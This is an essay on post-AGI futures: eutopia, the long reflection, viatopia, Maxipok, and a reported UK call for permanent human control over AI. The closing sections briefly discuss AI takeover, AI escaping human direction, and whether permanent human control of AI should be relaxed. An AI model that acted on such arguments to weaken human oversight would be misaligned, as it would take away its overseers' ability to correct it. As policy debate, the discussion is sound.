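Many people would say that a world of free, happy and peaceful societies would be a good permanent outcome, even if something better was possible. In Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome post-AGI?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. They have a strong intuition in favour of the guarantee, but conclude that this intuition is mistaken.

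MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value by the gambles that would be worth taking. On this scale, a critic who thinks it would be wrong to exchange common-sense utopia for even a 50% chance of the best future is valuing that utopia at more than half of the best. To persuade this critic, MacAskill and Moorhouse have to show that the judgement is unreliable, and their main argument is that the theories supporting it have odd implications. But linear theories imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia, which Forethought concedes can seem fanatical. When every theory has some consequence that is hard to accept, it is reasonable to give considerable weight to the judgement that a wonderful world is worth keeping.

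Uncertainty about which view is right does not clearly favour either side. Forethought gives an example in which someone divides their confidence equally among three views. Two give common-sense utopia a score of 0.8, and the third, a linear view, gives it 0.0001. The average is about 0.53, which would make it a mostly great future. But this treats the difference between extinction and the best future as equally important on all three views. Forethought thinks the more plausible ways of comparing the views make that difference larger on the linear view, which would lower the average.

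The critic's case is strongest when a future falls short without harming anyone. If nobody settles a distant galaxy, nobody is there to suffer, so people who think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone will see nothing wrong with leaving it empty. But other items on Forethought's list do involve harm to someone. A society that owned conscious digital minds and gave them poor lives would be wronging them, however pleasant it was for everyone else. If they seemed content, that would prove little, because their makers could have designed them to be. So even if most people would gladly live in a divided world, it would be good only if its societies also treated the minds they create well.

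## The long reflection and viatopia: planning without a final state

Nobody yet knows which digital minds can suffer, or how much it matters if distant galaxies stay empty. A civilisation that permanently settled such questions in the next few decades would probably get some of them wrong. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have therefore suggested that people first make themselves safe, then postpone irreversible decisions until they better understand what is valuable. They call this period the long reflection.

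Ord described the plan in *The Precipice* (2020), which Hanson's *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021) quotes at length. Humanity would first reach "existential security", meaning that the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. During the reflection, people would avoid any bold step that might lock in much of the future, such as adopting radically new biological forms, until they were confident of the broad direction. They would set out to achieve humanity's potential only after the reflection.

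The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, suggested a long reflection of perhaps tens of thousands of years (quoted in MichaelA's 2020 *Quotes about the long reflection*), and MacAskill once mentioned a million. If civilisation could last a billion years, even a million-year reflection would take up only 0.1% of that time. Waiting would therefore sacrifice little, provided that people survived the delay and eventually acted on what they had learned.

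### Could anyone hold the world still?

Hanson doubts that humanity could avoid hard-to-reverse changes for centuries. Small choices by many people add up, and within a few decades they can change a society so deeply that reversing the change would be enormously expensive. The world's cities, for instance, were rebuilt around the car without a vote, and few could now do without it. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger coordination than preventing nuclear war, and Hanson thinks it would require a true world government.

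He also fears that the reflection would never end. People who grew up in a static world of discussion would come to see it as proper, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prevent that indefinitely. Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), asks why people who could sustain a shared philosophical project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. Stocker also doubts that anyone could eliminate existential risk without making momentous and irreversible decisions, including some that people had hoped to postpone.

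Ord asks for less than Hanson supposes. He guesses that the world needs only the few binding international rules required to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone, and he warns that a single world state could make bad values permanent. Some changes cannot be undone but do not close off other futures. People could not now forget how to write, for example, but writing gave them more choices. A long reflection would have to prevent only the much smaller set of changes that do close off other futures, such as private claims on other stars, governments that nobody can remove, and weapons that could kill everyone.

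Even the short list would need a powerful enforcer. A group that launched ships to the stars early could take much of the future from everyone still deliberating, so someone would have to be able to stop any launch anywhere. Hanson's objection therefore still holds in a weaker form. A reflection need not freeze daily life, but it does require an authority that might be hard to remove.

The thinking might also go badly. One of Hanson's readers worried that the ideas best at spreading would win, whether or not they were true. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether past moral progress might have been luck that another thousand years of change would reverse. MacAskill replied that moral progress is not in general a random walk. The abolition of slavery supports him, since enslaved people in every century had strong reasons to resist slavery. But it also suggests that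 moral progress depends partly on whether people with grievances can act on them, so people would probably learn less from a reflection made up only of seminars than from one that allowed protest and experiment.

### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one kind of viatopia, a society on course for a near-best future that it has not yet chosen. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), he compares viatopia to a good education, which helps a teenager who has no idea what to do in life, and to high ground, which lost travellers should look for even if they don't know where to go.

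*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), a forum copy of the essay, gives an exact definition of a viatopia in a footnote. It is a society whose expected value is at least 50% of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If people have an 80% chance of surviving and surviving futures are worth 10% of the best, today's world has about 8% of the best outcome's expected value. The definition is less cautious than the word "waystation" suggests. It doesn't separately require safety, so a society with a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of extinction would just qualify.

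MacAskill also thinks the reflection need not take long, because superintelligent AI could think through a great deal quickly. If it thought 1,000 times as fast as people do, it could get through 10,000 years of argument in ten years. This would answer much of Hanson's objection, since he accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. People would still need enough time to decide whether they believed the AI's conclusions.

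Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it. MacAskill thinks they have a bad record, even apart from the atrocities some of them committed, because each generation's perfect society has looked obviously wrong to its descendants. The philosopher Karl Popper instead recommended "piecemeal engineering", fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. The futurist Kevin Kelly calls a similar approach protopianism. MacAskill finds much to like in it, but doubts that it can help people decide which problem to put first when AI creates many at once. For instance, curing diseases sooner and developing AI more carefully are both good aims, but pursuing one may delay the other.

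In an 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin pointed out to MacAskill that an AI that might soon kill everyone is an urgent problem too. MacAskill replied that such a risk is harder to assess than existing deaths and poverty, and that protopianism offers no way to rank problems. This is fair, although many people who solve problems one at a time do rank them by how much harm they could do. The two approaches differ most over harms that would appear only after centuries, such as an unfair division of space.

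MacAskill's list of conditions begins with things that would help a society whatever its goals, an idea he adapts from the philosopher John Rawls. These include material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk, and the ability to trade and to avoid war. Other conditions help a society choose its direction. It should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, and make decisions in ways that help people realise what they value. It should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

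David Mathers, a reader of the forum copy, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. The comparison with education partly answers this, because most parents can recognise a good school without knowing their child's future career. But some of the conditions for viatopia are as controversial as any utopia. MacAskill acknowledges that many people who worry about existential risk want power highly concentrated, so that one strong authority can guide everyone through the danger. He wants power spread widely, because a single ruler would probably have mistaken values.

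Another reader, Wei Dai, who has also written about the long reflection, objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most lack the ability or the philosophical training to reflect well. Dai thinks a solution might require a philosophical method convincing enough for everyone to accept. *The Long (Self-)Correction* raises a similar worry, that people are too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies until they have gone through a long process of improvement, which might fail. Trade between people with different values would reduce the need for agreement, but they could still bargain for the wrong things.

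A third reader proposed steering by markets, with governments taxing harmful side effects and preventing monopolies. Ord replied that the theorems economists cite for this show only that ideal markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. An outcome in which one person lives in paradise and eight billion others live in misery could meet that description. Governments might first have to redistribute wealth radically to reach a good outcome, and the reader agreed that redistribution was important.

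### Staying long enough and still being able to leave

A society meant to be temporary has to be stable enough to survive and open enough for people to move on from it. These aims can conflict, because whatever protects it from enemies also hinders people who have good reasons to move on.

Suppose a world council of 100 members reviews the reflection once a century, and each member independently has a 90% chance of voting to end it. If all of them must agree, the chance of ending it at any one review is about 0.003%, and the reflection will last nearly four million years on average. If two thirds are enough, it will almost certainly end at the first review, but a temporary majority could then commit everyone to a mistake. The reflection could instead end by default unless the council renewed it at each review, but if renewal needed unanimity, one impatient member could end it for everybody.

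Much therefore depends on the procedure. Wiblin compared viatopia to a constitutional convention, where people who disagree about laws may still agree on how to make them. MacAskill thought this was a great analogy. He described about 40 people debating in a room for three months and producing a set of procedures for the United States. They locked in some ideas, he said, but also a method that allowed experiment, free debate and later change, which is very different from locking in absolute power for one family.

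Procedures can still protect particular outcomes. Until 1808, the American Constitution barred any amendment banning the import of slaves, and it still bars any amendment that takes away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. The protection for the slave trade at least had an expiry date. A long reflection could also set expiry dates, especially for rules its founders accepted only to get everyone to sign.

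### Surviving and doing better

Whether any of this deserves effort now depends partly on what else people could do for the distant future. Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a world tyranny that nobody could escape.

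MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), argue that the rule leaves out too much. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if people do avoid it. If an action changes these to *P*′ and *K*′, it changes the expected value of the future by

(*P*′ − *P*) × *K* + *P*′ × (*K*′ − *K*).

Under Maxipok, only the first half counts. In one example, small terrorist groups can build weapons that would kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future permanently 5% less valuable. The gain is 0.01 × 1 and the loss is 1 × 0.05, so the government would leave the world 4% worse off, but it is still the right choice under Maxipok.

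This result depends on the danger lasting only one century. If every later century brought another 1% risk, the chance of surviving six centuries without the government would be about 94%, so accepting the 5% loss would be better. The example is therefore strongest if people could find a less oppressive defence against the weapons fairly soon.

Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly all futures were either superb or almost worthless. One argument that they are is that any reasonably good civilisation might tend towards the best one. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. Another argument is that the best use of resources could be thousands of times better than any other. They are undecided about that, but point out that several groups might divide the resources. If people who would use their share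 perfectly held 30% of space, the future would be worth at least 30% as much as the best one, and actions today could make that share somewhat larger or smaller.

Some people doubt that anything except extinction can affect the far future, because they expect all other changes to fade. MacAskill and Assadi think a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They add that the doubters should not defend Maxipok. If only the survival of some civilisation descended from ours mattered, there would be little reason to prevent AI from replacing humanity, since the AIs would continue that civilisation.

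However, Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can be useful despite exceptions. Rival governments can agree that they want to survive much more easily than they can agree on which values should shape the future. MacAskill and Assadi propose instead that we avoid harmful lock-ins and improve any that happen, which covers more cases but gives less guidance in each.

The survival and flourishing calculation measures how much Maxipok might miss. Let *S* be the chance of survival and *F* the value of surviving futures as a share of the best. The loss from poor futures is *S* × (1 − *F*), and the loss from not surviving is (1 − *S*) × *F*. With the earlier figures of 80% and 10%, the first loss is 36 times the second. MacAskill notes in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) that raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to just 12.5% would then do as much good as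 removing every threat to survival. The ratio changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Chance of survival | Value of surviving futures | Loss from poor futures ÷ loss from not surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 50% | 10% | 9 |
| 80% | 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 80% | 1 |

Poor futures are the larger problem whenever *S* is greater than *F*. If surviving futures are worth 10% of the best, the risk of catastrophe only has to be below 90%, as MacAskill noted in a reply to readers of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025). He added that the argument gets much weaker as the risk rises. Someone who expects a common-sense utopia and values it at 80% of the best would see the two problems as equally large.

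Poor futures may account for a larger loss than not surviving, but that loss may also be harder to reduce. Even if it were 36 times as large, work on survival would do nearly three times as much good if a year's work removed 1% of the loss from not surviving but only 0.01% of the loss from poor futures. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his approach, and claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. He also argues that a world that narrowly escaped extinction would probably be badly coordinated, which would make its survival worth less than average.

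People who accept his case would add some projects to their plans. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on claiming territory in space, and clauses that make major treaties lapse unless governments renew them. They also want power over AGI spread widely, so that no single country or company dominates if permanent decisions come early.

### Whether to fix a good outcome or wait

Suppose people could permanently establish a society worth 40% of the best, or wait for one worth 90% and risk ending with nothing. If waiting succeeds with probability *p*, it is worth 0.9 × *p*, so it is the better choice when

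*p* > 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 44%.

A long wait makes this hard to achieve. At a 1% risk of final disaster per century, the chance of getting through 10,000 years is about 37%, which is too low even if everyone would certainly agree on what to do afterwards. For a million-year wait, the risk would have to be below about one in 12,000 per century. This is a good reason for Ord to put security first and for MacAskill to prefer a faster reflection.

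The threshold also depends on what happens if waiting fails. If the result were pleasant stagnation worth 10% of the best future, waiting would need to succeed only 37.5% of the time. If the result were a tyranny half as bad as the best future is good, waiting would need to succeed about 64% of the time.

People may also be able to change their minds. Suppose waiting has a 20% chance of ending in disaster, a 30% chance of leading to the better society, and a 50% chance of ending with people giving up and establishing the 40% society after all. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.47, which is more than the 0.4 from fixing the outcome now, even though waiting probably won't lead to the better society. A plan for waiting should therefore try to keep the second-best choice available.

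These calculations assume that a good society can last. If both societies had the same chance of lasting, the threshold would still be 44%, because that chance would reduce both values by the same proportion. But a society designed to resist change might well be more durable than a better, more open one. If the first were sure to last and the second had an even chance, the threshold would rise to about 89%. If no good society could last, people would have less reason to give up present benefits for a long reflection, and more reason to make recovery from bad periods easier.

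The value of striving could raise or lower the threshold. If a finished society lost something by having nothing left to strive for, the better one might be worth 70% of the best future instead of 90%, which would raise the threshold to about 57%. But searching for a better society would also be a kind of striving. If that effort were worth 5% of the best future regardless of the result, the original threshold would fall to about 39%. Ten thousand years of effort could be worth that much in a billion-year future only if its value were far out of proportion to its duration.

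A reader of Forethought's newsletter took this further and proposed viatopia "all the way down", a society that always treats its answers as provisional and keeps trying to get better at improving. Stocker asked why people would ever stop, and on this view someone who values striving can easily answer that they shouldn't. People could still settle planets and start families while they kept looking for better answers, as long as they left room to correct what they had done.

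### A call for permanent human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on the core principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) explains that he fears a tipping point where AI improves itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants the group's members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check their work. AI should also serve purposes such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

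The strongest argument for the principle is that people can give up control later, but may never get it back from an AI with bad goals. The technical evidence also favours caution. Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Human control would therefore protect the time and freedom to choose that a viatopia needs.

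The principle would not protect people from one another. A dictator with perfectly obedient AI would satisfy it as well as a democracy would. Burnham said elected governments should shape the future of AI, but none of the four guardrails limits what a government may do with AI it controls. Other measures would be needed to meet MacAskill's condition that power be widely spread.

The word "always" would also settle some questions that a long reflection should leave open. If some AIs turn out to be conscious, permanent human control would deny them any say in how they live. It might stop people from choosing a wiser AI as a judge, or from becoming machines themselves, unless the agreement defined "human" broadly. But a reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* warned that granting rights to digital beings could disempower humans almost immediately, because the digital beings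 would greatly outnumber them. Another reader replied that a world full of happy digital beings would still be flourishing. Neither side's argument is strong enough to justify a permanent decision now.

Suppose the principle cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 5%, and that a takeover would make the future worthless. MacAskill and Assadi's formula implies that a permanent rule would then be worth having only if it lowered the value of surviving futures by less than about 5%. A temporary rule might give most of the same protection while lowering that value much less. For example, governments could promise to keep humans in control for 20 years and then decide whether to renew the promise. They would also need to decide who could vote on renewal. If only humans voted, they would be deciding whether to keep their own power. If AIs voted too, whoever could copy the most AIs might win.

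A G20 declaration would not be legally binding, so the word "always" would not lock anything in by itself. The word could matter much more if developers trained their AIs to uphold the principle and those AIs then helped train their successors. The wording might then last far longer than the politicians intended.
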